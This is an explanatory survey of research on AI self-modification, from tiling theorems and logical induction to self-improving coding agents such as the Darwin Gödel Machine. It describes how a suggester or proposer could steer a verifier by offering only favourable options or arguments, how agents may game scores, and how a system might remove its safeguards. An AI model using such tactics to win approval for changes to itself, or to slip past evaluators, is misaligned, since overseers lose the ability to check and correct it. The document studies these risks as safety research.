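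The shrinking error also matters more for rare events. Suppose the error is 0.01 on the day of the decision. If the reasoner sees a 40% chance that it will later be more than 90% confident, the theorem guarantees a present confidence of at least (0.36 − 0.01) / 0.4, or about 87%, in those cases. If it sees only a 1% chance, the theorem guarantees nothing, because the error is larger than 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. An agent worried about unlikely disasters would have to wait until the error was far smaller.

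Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They designed it to meet only two of their 17 requirements for good reasoning, that it is computable and that efficient traders can't exploit it. Ten others, including self-trust, then follow. Two that it fails are efficiency and the ability to choose what to think about. It spends its time on an ever-growing list of traders and can't concentrate on the question that matters for the decision at hand.

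The more basic limitation is that Pₙ and Pₘ come from the same algorithm, which nobody has altered in between. Philosophers have met a similar problem with people. In 1984, Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle of reflection for a person's later opinions. If P₀ stands for present probabilities and P₁ for later ones, as in the notation of Spohn (2023), the principle is

P₀(A, given that P₁(A) = x) = x

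For example, if you learned that tomorrow morning you would be 80% confident of rain, you should be 80% confident of it now. The principle is sensible for someone who will learn more and reason properly in the meantime, but it fails for someone who expects to be drunk. A guest at a party may know that by midnight he will be 99% confident that he can drive home safely, and still think now that he probably can't.

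A logical inductor can trust its later probabilities because its reasoning never becomes impaired. An agent that rewrites its own reasoning might impair it, and a parent agent needs to find out whether it has. The self-trust theorem cannot settle this, because it assumes that the reasoning stays unimpaired.

It also deals only with beliefs. Two parcel robots might give the same probability to every sentence about the roads but have different goals, one to deliver parcels and the other to collect them. A parent has to know how its successor will act on its beliefs, a question Demski and colleagues later approached through agents that maximise expected utility.

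### Estimates that a new argument can overturn

Another way to reason without proof starts from mathematicians' habit of treating events as independent. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) takes as its first example the twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. A random number near N is prime with probability about 1 / ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, the chance that both are true is about 1 / (ln N)². The sum of these chances over all N grows without limit, so we should expect infinitely many pairs.

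The method predicts about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100. There are four, which is high but could be chance. The method can also be badly wrong. It predicts just as many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Anyone who notices this must discard that estimate. The known corrections raise the twin prime estimate by only about 30%, but until there is a proof, nobody can rule out a further correction that changes it completely.

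We can make such estimates even when neither proof nor experiment is feasible. SHA-256 is a standard procedure that scrambles data into 256 bits. No computer could try all 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit inputs to see whether any produces 256 zeros. If we treat the output bits as independent coin flips, the chance that at least one input does so is about 63%.

A parent might use similar arguments to estimate how often a successor's code would do something harmful, but it would need rules for combining them. Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a quantity and any number of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. It returns a default guess even with no arguments, whereas a proof checker returns nothing until it receives a proof.

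They list six properties that a good estimator should have. It should return the right value for a constant, and its estimate for a sum should be the sum of its estimates for the terms. Its estimates should agree with anything that has been proved. Irrelevant arguments should not change its estimates, and neither should reordering or repeating arguments. If nothing suggests that two quantities are related, its estimate for their product should be the product of its estimates for each.

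Simple estimators fail to satisfy all of these properties. Suppose an estimator returns the midpoint between the highest and lowest values that anyone has proved possible. Let A and B each be either 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. The estimator gives each of the four possible combinations a probability of one half, so the probabilities add up to 2. They should add up to 1, because exactly one combination must be the real one. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties.

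They suggested that a heuristic estimator might be able to trust itself where a proof system can't. This is plausible because an agent can trust an estimator if it expects the errors to cancel out on average, whereas trusting a proof checker requires believing that none of its verdicts will ever be false. The estimator can also withdraw an estimate when given a better argument, so a mistake need not be permanent.

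The same flexibility would be a weakness if the estimator were used to approve self-modifications. Christiano and colleagues do not expect every valid argument to improve an estimate, since an argument may account for one correlation but omit another that would have cancelled it. A proposer seeking approval for its successor could therefore present only the favourable arguments. A proof checker doesn't have this weakness, because no selection of valid proofs from true axioms can establish something false.

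In 2024, Christiano, Neyman, Xu and two co-authors returned to self-trust, arguing that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it estimates a quantity at 5,000, its estimate of the difference between the true value and 5,000, based on the same arguments, should be zero. This resembles the rule that a logical inductor can't expect its probability to move in a particular direction. Garrabrant and colleagues could prove their rule for their algorithm, but Christiano and his co-authors found it hard even to determine whether a given estimator met the stronger versions of theirs. When they tried to design estimators whose errors averaged zero, they met obstacles in both problems they studied.

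## Successors that maximise expected utility, 2013 to 2026

A logical inductor can come to trust its later beliefs, but a parent also has to trust what its successor will do with such beliefs. Proofs are little help with this when the outcome of an action is uncertain. For example, a parcel robot choosing between two roads can only estimate which will be quicker. The standard rule for such choices is to take the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

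### A coin that the suggester has already seen

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft uses a coin to show what can go wrong when an agent treats an expected value like a proof. An action pays $50 if a hidden fair coin shows heads and $10 if it shows tails, an average of $30. The agent accepts any action that pays at least $20 on average. As in Fallenstein and Soares's design, a suggester proposes actions and a verifier decides whether to carry them out. The suggester has seen the coin and proposes the action only when it shows tails. The verifier hasn't seen the coin, so it calculates an average of $30 and approves the action. The agent therefore gets $10 every time it acts.

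The verifier's arithmetic was correct, but it overlooked that the suggester had chosen to make the proposal. If it knew the suggester's habits, it would conclude that the coin showed tails and lower its estimate to $10. New information can overturn a probabilistic conclusion in this way, but not a valid proof. A verifier that relies on averages therefore has to consider where its suggestions came from.

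Suppose a parent agent proves that its successor will take only actions worth at least $20 by the parent's present estimates. The parent still can't conclude that it will get at least $20 on average, because by the time the successor acts, it may have learned something that affects which of those actions it takes.

The parent could let the successor use information it gains later. But if the successor then sees tails, it knows that the action pays only $10, which is below the $20 threshold, so it does nothing. Across all tosses, it averages $25, while an agent that always acted would average $30. Accepting anything above a threshold is called satisficing. No fixed threshold works well for every state of knowledge, because $20 is too high after bad news and too low after good news.

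A verifier that maximises takes the action with the highest expected utility, so it needs no threshold, but the suggester can still steer it to a worse action. If the coin lands tails, the suggester can offer the coin action alongside a certain $20. The verifier picks the coin action, which it values at $30, and gets $10. The verifier could instead consider every possible action, but these include every program it might write, so it would never finish. A parent would also have to estimate how well a maximising successor will do before knowing what the successor will choose.

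### Löb's theorem with probabilities

In 2013, Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, which gave a reason for optimism. If the theorem did hold with "I can prove φ" replaced by "I give φ a probability of at least 90%", a reasoner who was certain of "if I give φ at least 90%, then φ is true" would also have to be certain of φ.

Let φ be the sentence 0 = 1. A coherent reasoner gives φ a probability of zero and, if it satisfies Christiano's reflection principle, is certain that this probability is below 90%. It is therefore certain of the statement "if φ has a probability of at least 90%, then φ is true", because the condition is false, but it doesn't believe φ. The proof of Löb's theorem relies on combining provable statements, and combining statements that are only probable can lower confidence at each step. Someone who is 90% sure of A and 90% sure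 of "if A then B" may be only 80% sure of B.

In a 2014 note, Yudkowsky looked for conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility in stages, and replace themselves after each stage, would approve successors like themselves. He found that one candidate condition failed because of the "optimiser's curse", a bias that affects anyone who picks the highest of several rough estimates.

For example, suppose two routes would each save a robot 10 minutes, and its estimate for each is equally likely to be 2 minutes too high or 2 minutes too low. The higher estimate is 12 minutes unless both are too low, so it averages 11 minutes, but the robot saves only 10. If one estimate is much rougher than the other, the robot will choose the route with the rougher estimate too often. A parent that knew this would prefer a successor that lowered its rougher estimates to one that simply chose the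 highest estimate. Yudkowsky constructed a condition that should let maximisers approve each other, but it was extremely artificial, and he was still looking for the exact requirements.

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, an online post from 2018, gives a proof sketch for agents that choose both an action and the next program to run at every step. One of its assumptions is "strategy stealing", that the agent can work out what any rival program would do next. Suppose the world rewards a dance that the agent only half remembers, and another program knows the steps. The agent has a reason to turn itself into that program unless it can work out the program's next move, in which case it can copy the move and keep its own way of making decisions.

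Another assumption is that the agent expects the same utility from "I take an action" as from the particular action it will take. An agent can violate this assumption if it treats its choice as independent of other people's predictions. In a guessing game against a perfect predictor, it may think that heads and tails each have an even chance of winning, although it knows it will lose whichever it picks.

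The proof did not satisfy its author. It needs exact equalities that logical inductors reach only in the limit, and it fails if the agent sometimes experiments with actions that it doesn't think are best. It also assumes a form of trust in later probabilities that the author became less sure of after a reader of the post questioned it. Strategy stealing is a serious restriction too, since an agent can't copy the moves of a program that is too slow for it to run.

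### When an earlier self trusts a later one

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues divide an agent's life into moments, each with a single decision. At each moment, the agent trusts a later self if it would not prefer to modify that self in any of a specified set of ways. A set of properties tiles if the agent trusts its later selves whenever the available modifications could remove those properties. A proof-based parent rejects a successor until it has a proof in the successor's favour, whereas here the agent leaves its later self unchanged unless it expects a modification to do better.

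The definition also works for two separate agents. It can describe a person deciding whether to leave an AI system's choices alone, or an AI system that is content to let people shut it down.

Agents that follow the usual decision theories often fail to tile. In a standard example, Omega, who can predict people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks you for $10. On tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth (100 − 10) / 2 = $45 on average. Once you have seen heads, paying loses you $10 and gains you nothing, so an agent that judges actions by what it now knows will refuse. Before the toss, such an agent would therefore want to modify itself into one that pays.

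Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. A UDT agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything, so it pays Omega. It calculates using its prior, the probabilities it had before any observations.

Some philosophers think there is no real conflict, because one theory identifies the best action and the other the best policy. Demski replies in the essay *coherent care* that a designer should judge a decision procedure by its average result over the whole problem, and that paying is better on that measure. He accepts that UDT's need for a prior is a real drawback, since it isn't clear what a real agent's prior should be or which mathematical truths it should contain.

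Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, considers one observation at a time. It chooses the action a that maximises

E(utility, given that my response to this observation is a)

where the average E uses the prior. This can go wrong when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose you ask an agent to press a red or a green button, erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is the second time, and ask it again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a probability p that its other choice is green, and that this doesn't depend on its present choice, green is worth 10p and red is worth 5(1 − p). It therefore presses red whenever p is below a third. In 2010, Dai fixed this with UDT 1.1, which chooses the whole policy at once and presses green both times.

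### Two easy theorems

UDT 1.1 tiles if the world is fair, meaning that an agent's success depends only on how it behaves. A fair world may penalise an agent for walking east but not for being written in Python. In the formal model, every self-modifying action has a harmless look-alike. For example, a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron can also pretend to do so.

For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy can use the look-alikes and make the same later choices without modifying anything. By fairness, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

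Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying because a UDT 1.1 agent makes every decision in one enormous calculation. Its earlier self therefore knows what its later self will do, which violates the Vingean principle. UDT 1.0 is more promising, since an agent using it can make one choice while still uncertain about the others.

UDT 1.0 tiles too if we add an assumption called policy coordination. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent must also judge each of that policy's actions to be at least as good as its own action in the same situation. This prevents the agent from getting stuck on the red button. The proof is short. The policy with the look-alikes is as good as the agent's own, so each of that policy's actions must be as good too. But this comes close to assuming that the agent's choices are good, which the agent was supposed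 to work out for itself.

### The main proof

The main theorem replaces policy coordination with assumptions about how the agent reasons. Suppose a parcel robot loads its van in the morning and meets a flooded road in the afternoon. It expects to deliver the following numbers of parcels:

| Morning | Detour in the afternoon | Wait in the afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Full load | 80 | 50 |
| Half load | 70 | 40 |

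In the morning, the robot can also rewire itself so that it will be bound to take the detour, or bound to wait. The theorem states that it will not strictly prefer to do this, given five assumptions:

- Limited self-modification: each modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and can't make that response a further modification.
- Fine-grained fairness: a modification is worth the same as its look-alike, given that the robot would make the forced choice anyway.
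- Faith in joint argmax: "argmax" means whichever option scores highest. If the robot plans to make the afternoon choice from the best morning-and-afternoon pair, whatever that turns out to be, it must expect at least as much as that pair is worth.
- Action coordination: the robot is certain that the afternoon choice in the best pair is also the one that will look best when considered alone.
- Knowledge of the decision procedure: the robot is certain that it chooses by UDT 1.0, though it needn't know which action this will lead to.

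Let m be any modification, m′ its look-alike, and b the afternoon choice it forces. The proof compares m with an ordinary morning action a that leaves the afternoon choice open.

1. By fairness, the value of m equals the value of m′ followed by b.
2. This is at most the value of the best pair of ordinary morning action and afternoon choice. In the table, the best pair is a full load and a detour, worth 80 parcels.
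3. By faith in joint argmax, some ordinary action a is worth at least this much if the robot will later make the afternoon choice from the best pair, whatever it is.
4. By action coordination, that choice is the same as "whatever looks best in the afternoon".
5. The robot already knows that it will do whatever looks best in the afternoon, so it can drop this condition. The ordinary action a, with the afternoon left open, is therefore worth at least as much as m.

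The robot has now justified leaving its later self alone by thinking about how that self makes decisions, without having to predict what it will decide.

The argument relies mainly on the assumption of faith in joint argmax. In the table, the robot can see at once that the detour is best. But suppose it hasn't finished comparing its options and thinks there is a one-in-six chance that it will end up waiting. Leaving the choice open is then worth (5 × 80 + 50) / 6 = 75 parcels, while rewiring itself to take the detour is worth 80, so it would rather rewire itself. Faith in joint argmax rules this case out. To satisfy the assumption with a million options instead of two, the agent would have to know the value of the best one without having found it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that it almost violates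 the Vingean principle.

The assumption also sets only a lower limit on the agent's confidence in its later choices. An agent that greatly overestimates how good those choices will be easily satisfies the assumption and sees no reason to modify itself. The theorem therefore shows when an agent will be content with its later self, but not whether that contentment is justified.

Demski and colleagues call the limits on self-modification "obviously severe". They think any theorem for learning agents will need some such limits, because an agent can't wait forever to see the results of a permanent change. Fairness also excludes the most ordinary reason for rewriting a program, which is to reach the same decisions with less computation, so the theorem doesn't show how an agent would choose between a slow routine and a fast one.

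### Agents that haven't finished thinking

The theorem also requires the agent to calculate expected values that contain its other expected values. Christiano's probabilistic logic could give these nested values a meaning, but it can't run on a computer, so Demski and colleagues want to base a more realistic theorem on logical induction.

A logical inductor makes a poor starting point for UDT, because an agent that does what it would have wanted at the beginning would be acting on nearly random beliefs. Demski and colleagues therefore want the agent to use what it has worked out since, unless it has a good reason not to.

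They illustrate this with a version of Omega's game in which the coin is biased and you see some practice tosses. If Omega's prediction takes account of the tosses you saw, you should too. If h is the chance of heads, paying is worth it when 100(1 − h) is greater than 10h, so h must be below 10/11. If Omega's prediction averages over all the tosses you might have seen, UDT ignores the evidence and pays as if the coin were fair. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat the results of its own calculations in the same way, but don't yet know how to define an "observation" in that case.

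One difficulty is that UDT requires the agent to consider every state of belief it might reach, and a sentence that lists all of tomorrow's probabilities is far longer than any sentence a logical inductor considers today. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposed extra rules for these long sentences. One requires today's probability for a sentence to equal the average of its possible probabilities tomorrow. The inductor then learns tomorrow's probabilities as if it had observed them.

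The rules still permit some odd beliefs. For example, an inductor could be certain that its probabilities will never change, and would then have to treat every change as an event it had thought impossible. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few more conditions would be enough for a tiling theorem.

### Attempts to weaken the main assumption

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned document written no earlier than September 2025, directly addresses the main assumption. It appears on the website of Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics. Ed is probably Eduard Kapelko, because he lists a paper on cyclic ablation among his projects, and Kapelko (2025) wrote *Cyclic Ablation*, which describes experiments on removing deception from a small language model.

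The document's first theorem allows the agent to undervalue its later choice by some amount ε. In that case, no modification looks more than ε better than leaving the choice open. In the parcel example, ε is 5, because the robot values its open choice at 75 parcels instead of 80. The proof uses faith in joint argmax only once, and no later step can enlarge the error, so the final error is at most ε.

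A small error might still be enough to make an agent modify itself. The document therefore considers agents that face the same choice many times, and claims that their average error falls to zero as they learn. But the average can fall to zero even if an agent keeps making rare, bad mistakes. An agent that makes one on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on has made only seven by day 1,000,000, but one of those could be a permanent change to its goal.

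These later theorems need extra conditions. One requires that the agent's present action give no information about its later choice. Another drops this condition but requires the agent to try every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though less and less frequently. The agent tries the look-alikes instead of the modifications, so it never has to rewrite itself to experiment. But trying every combination would be a bad policy if some ordinary actions were disastrous, and the document acknowledges that an agent with only one chance can't use it. The first theorem is a modest but useful improvement. The rest depend on a long series of lemmas that other mathematicians would need to check.

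### Keeping the learning procedure fixed

Developers might avoid most of these problems by never letting the agent change its outermost level. A fixed learning procedure could produce a very capable program that never redesigns the procedure. Developers already train neural networks in much this way. Researchers could then concentrate on what the procedure tends to produce.

Demski has replied that if nobody understands the algorithms a system has learned, nobody can rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. He also thinks it isn't enough to know what a learning procedure would eventually produce, because interesting systems would take too long to reach that point. Developers can forbid self-modification, but they then have to make sure that a system that would remove its safeguards never gets the chance. He would rather build safeguards that the system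 would not choose to remove.

This is a good reason to study whether an agent would want to keep its safeguards, even if its makers don't intend to let it rewrite itself, but it doesn't show that fixed procedures are a bad idea. Anyone who could prove that the learned program couldn't change the outer level would need much less from a tiling theorem. Demski replies that such a proof would be hard to find for programs nobody understands, which is also an obstacle to applying his own theorems to them.

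He has lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling. He expects probabilistic results to be strong enough, and their solutions to look less suspicious. He also thinks it is better to prove safety properties of the system as a whole than to prove that every action is safe.

### Who still works on the problem

In 2024, MIRI prioritised policy and public communication, and its agent foundations team left. Late that year, Demski knew of nobody else from the earlier tiling work who was still pursuing it. He had no funding for the project and recruited collaborators through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme.

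Demski finished another manuscript, *Communication & Trust*, in September 2025. In *coherent care*, he says he is gathering his thoughts for a further tiling theorem. He hopes to extend the theory to agents that are uncertain about their own values, or that describe the world in different terms from the people they serve. He, Hsia and Rapoport wrote in 2025 that tiling theorems still had "a long way to go" before they could yield much practical advice.

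## Evolutionary self-modification with language models, 2023 to 2026

While Demski and others looked for conditions under which an agent would approve its successor, programmers began building agents that rewrite their own code and then test whether the result works better. These agents rely on language models, neural networks trained on text that can write working programs. A coding agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, often called the scaffold. The scaffold gives the model its instructions, lets it run commands and edit files, and controls when it stops. Because the scaffold is a program, a coding agent can edit its own scaffold.

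An early example, the Self-Taught Optimizer of 2023, used a language model to improve a program that improved other programs. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the later Gödel Agent, which changes its own functions while it runs. The Self-Improving Coding Agent of 2025 edits its whole scaffold, and the version with the best score makes the next edit. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) reports that this agent's success rate on a sample of programming problems rose from 17% to 53%.

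### The Darwin Gödel Machine, step by step

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the best-known of these systems, the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with scores on programming problems. They argued that most changes to such an agent cannot in practice be proved beneficial. For example, even a seemingly helpful new tool for running tests could confuse a language model that had learned to work with different tools. A proof would need axioms describing how the model behaves, and nobody knows how to write those.

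The search starts with one simple agent, built on Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The system then goes through these steps 80 times:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, which contains every working agent so far.
2. It picks one of the parent's failed problems at random. Another language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of the failed attempt and proposes a general improvement to the agent. (Sometimes the system uses a goal that its designers wrote in advance, such as not handing in empty answers.)
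3. The parent makes the improvement in a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 problems, then on 50 more if it does well enough. The strongest agents face 200 in all.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it goes into the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, gives the formula for picking a parent. An agent that solves a fraction s of its problems and already has c successors gets the weight

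1 / [(1 + e^(5 − 10s)) × (1 + c)]

where e is about 2.718. An agent that solves 50% of its problems and has four successors gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no successors gets 0.27, so the system is almost three times as likely to pick it. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of becoming a parent.

A successor can have different tools, instructions and working methods from its parent, but it can't change the language model's weights, the problems, the scoring, the rules for picking parents, or the prompt that asks o1 for an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues would like future versions to retrain the language model as well, but thought this would take too much computation for a first experiment.

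AI developers already use their models to help build new ones. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this estimate. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI claimed to have an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and set a target of having an automated researcher by March 2028.

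### From 20% to 50% on a flawed benchmark

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested their agents on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of programming problems from open-source Python projects. The agent reads a problem description and edits the project's code, then hidden tests check the result. The first agent solved 20.0% of a subset of these problems. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0%.

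The researchers also ran two controls. In one, the first agent made all the edits, even as its descendants improved, and the best score was 39%. In the other, each working agent replaced its parent instead of joining an archive, and the best score was 23%. The public logs contain only one run of each version on this benchmark, so luck may explain part of the gap between 50% and 39%.

The best agent could view and replace individual lines, whereas the first agent could only handle whole files. It also made several attempts at a problem and used a language model to choose between them. Two of its ancestors had scored below their own parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

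The evolved scaffold also helped other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19.0% of 200 problems and the evolved one solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the figures were 23.0% and 33.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the scaffold evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of problems, compared with 14.2% for the original.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues had chosen SWE-bench Verified because people had checked that its problems were solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems (27.6% of the benchmark) that language models often failed. According to *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, 2026), at least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed"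 that September.

These faults matter more for the search than for the comparison between the first agent and the best one. Both agents used the same language model, so problems it had seen in training can't by themselves explain the higher score, although better tools may have helped it use what it remembered. But failures guide the search, and the audit implies that about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems have tests that may reject a correct answer. If agents fail nearly all of these problems, and the subset resembles the whole benchmark, the problems account for about a third of the failures of an agent that scores 50%. In those cases, o1 may have looked for a fault in an agent that had answered correctly.

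### How it compares with a genetic algorithm

| | Classical genetic algorithm | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Random | A language model writes them after reading about a failure |
| Parents | Often two, with their code spliced together | One |
| Older candidates | Most disappear after each generation | Every working agent stays in the archive |
| Result | Often unreadable | Ordinary Python code, with a written proposal for each change |
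| Selection | By score | By score, with a preference for agents that have few successors |

Informed changes make the search much shorter than random ones do. Thompson tested 50 circuits in each of 5,000 generations, while the Darwin Gödel Machine needed only 80 attempts. Lenat found that a random change to a large program usually breaks it, but 49% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits on SWE-bench produced a working agent.

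Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, added a method similar to breeding from two parents. If one agent has solved a problem that another failed, the failing agent reads the records of both attempts and writes its own version of whatever helped, without copying the other agent's code. An agent can also compare two of its own failures to narrow down the cause. Suppose each problem depends on five parts of the scaffold, two of which are the same for both problems. If a single fault caused both failures, it must be in one of the two shared parts. On Polyglot, this method raised the score of a fairly small open model from 50.8% to 93.3%.

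Because the scaffold's code is readable, a programmer can follow each change and see what it was meant to do. This partly answers the old complaint that nobody can inspect an evolved program. But the reason written down before a change may not be why the score rose, and the language model inside the scaffold is as hard to understand as before. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that many rounds of self-modification could make the scaffold hard to follow too.

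Selection by score still misses any fault the tests don't cover, such as a security hole. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the scoring code away from the agents, which prevents the most direct cheating, but an agent may still score well without doing the job as intended.

### Whether an edit fixes the failure behind it

A language model may read about a failure and then write an edit that doesn't help fix it. Rong He used the Darwin Gödel Machine's public logs to find out how often the edits help. The system picks the failure at random, so the logs can be treated as a randomised experiment. If edits address the failures that prompted them, successors should solve those problems more often than the other problems their parents failed.

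Suppose a parent failed 30 problems and its successor solves 3 of them. If the choice of failure made no difference, there is a 10% chance that the chosen problem is one of the three. Adding up these chances over 145 edits, we would expect successors to solve 16.4 of the chosen problems. They solved only 12, or 8.3%, compared with 11.6% of their parents' other failures. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 8.2 points worse to 2.0 points better on the chosen problems, so there is no evidence in the logs that the edits were aimed at those failures. The analysis could have missed a small effect, but it had a 96% chance of detecting an advantage of 10 points.

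Reading about failures may still have been useful. The prompt calls for general improvements, and these may help equally with many problems. Early in the run, three different failures led to the same proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines.

But a typical edit achieved little overall, fixing about 7 of 58 problems and breaking about 6 others. Rong He simulated the search with edits that made no difference on average but whose effects varied as much as those of the real edits. The best score still rose to 51% in the median simulation, close to the real 50%. For the controls, the simulations gave 44% with a fixed editor and 24% without an archive, compared with real scores of 39% and 23%. Selection among edits that don't help on average could therefore account for the whole rise, as in a genetic algorithm. Because the simulations took their settings from the same logs, they show that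 this explanation is possible but don't rule out others.

Letting agents edit themselves does seem to have one advantage, based on the logs. When the first agent made every edit, 33% of its attempts produced a working successor, compared with 49% for agents that edited their own code. The first agent's success rate fell from 42% in the first half of the run to 23% in the second, as the agents it edited became less like it.

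In a separate experiment, Rong He gave a small language model, Qwen3-4B, three lines of instructions for answering 180 questions. The model then saw one of its wrong answers, along with the right one, and rewrote its instructions. This time the edits targeted the failure, fixing the chosen question in 14 of 27 cases (52%), compared with 27% of the other wrong answers. But accuracy over all 180 questions fell by an average of 19 percentage points, largely because many rewrites dropped or changed a line that kept answers short and in the right format.

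The rewrites did better when Rong He had planted mistakes in the instructions, such as a rule to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. In those cases, accuracy rose by an average of 5.4 points. Even then, the model often misidentified what was wrong. Another planted rule told it to write numbers as words, so it answered "five" where the test required "5". The model usually either overlooked this rule or concluded that it had failed to follow it, and none of the 12 rewrites prompted by this mistake fixed the rule.

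In a follow-up, the model could no longer edit the line about format, and the average loss from rewriting good instructions was at most about 1 point. The follow-up differed in other ways too, but it suggests that developers can prevent much of the damage by not letting the agent edit a few essential parts.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, questioned the assumption that the agents with the best scores make the best parents. Their system evaluates an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants.

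Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 problems, and its two successors solve 4 of 20 each. Agent B solves 8 of 20, but its two successors solve 12 of 20 each. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A, because A has the higher score. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B, because B's clade (B and its successors) has solved 32 of 60 problems, while A's has solved 20 of 60.

A success rate based on a few results can mislead, so the system chooses the parent partly at random. For each agent, it draws a random number that tends to be close to the clade's success rate, and closer the more results there are. The agent with the highest number becomes the parent. In the simplest version, the average draw after s successes and f failures is (1 + s) / (2 + s + f), which is 34% for A and 53% for B. An agent with no results yet averages 50%, so new agents have a chance of being chosen.

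*Huxley-Gödel Machine* also contains a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing how good an agent's descendants will be is enough to simulate the Gödel machine. This makes sense because Schmidhuber's machine also judges a rewrite by everything that follows from it. But in practice the system has to estimate how good the descendants will be from the few it has tested, so its choices don't have the certainty of a proof.

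Darzi and colleagues ran this way of choosing parents 12 times with each of two language models on each of two benchmarks, then tested the winners on problems not used in the search. Average gains over the starting scaffold were 3.7 to 6.6 points. They had also tried 96 edits, each at most two steps from the starting scaffold. The best of these gave two-fifths to two-thirds of the gain, so much of the benefit didn't require a long line of descendants.

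Other evaluations are also mixed. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) compares 16 winners of such searches with the agents they started from. Eight solved problems more consistently and could solve a wider range, but three did worse on both. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025), which covers systems that design agents by repeated sampling and testing, concludes that the gains rarely justify the cost.

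### Letting agents change the editor and the evaluator

The Darwin Gödel Machine works best on programming because an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at editing itself, while one that gets better at writing poems does not. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore put the part that solves problems and the part that writes edits into a single program that can rewrite both. Because the editing part can edit itself, this design doesn't need the extra levels of evolution in Schmidhuber's 1987 design.

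The agents' accuracy at predicting whether a conference had accepted a scientific paper rose from 0% to 71%. The 0% is misleading because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 59% after the researchers adapted its prompt to the task by hand, and the difference between 59% and 71% was not statistically significant.

A transfer test gives better evidence that the editors improved. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved to judge papers and train simulated robots, and gave their editors 50 attempts to produce an agent that could grade solutions to difficult mathematics problems. The best agents reached a median accuracy of 63%, while those made by the original editor stayed at 0%. Transferring only the editor gave a gain of 62 points, compared with 10 points for transferring only the part that solves problems. The evolved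 editors kept records of past scores and notes on what had worked. The original grading agent had also failed because of its format, so part of the evolved editors' advantage may have been noticing such faults sooner.

The head start made little difference in a longer run. After 200 rounds in which the editors could keep changing, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 64% and those without it 61%, a gap that could be due to chance. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. In their main experiments, they did not let the agents change the scoring or the choice of parents, partly for safety.

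Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, allowed the scoring to change. This helps with tasks such as writing scientific papers, whose quality no simple test can measure. An evaluator agent grades the papers and evolves along with the agents that write them. The evaluator stays the same for a fixed period so that scores remain comparable. Rival evaluators then compete on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that people have accepted or rejected. The winner takes over, and the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator.

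Replacing the evaluator can lower accuracy on this kind of example by only a limited amount. Suppose each evaluator's measured accuracy is within 2 points of its true accuracy. A new evaluator that measures at least as well as the old one can then be at most 4 points less accurate, because the old one may look 2 points worse than it is and the new one 2 points better. But an evaluator can do well on the fixed examples and still misjudge papers that evolved to score well with it. Iacob and colleagues therefore also reward new evaluators for rejecting machine-written papers that the previous evaluator accepted.

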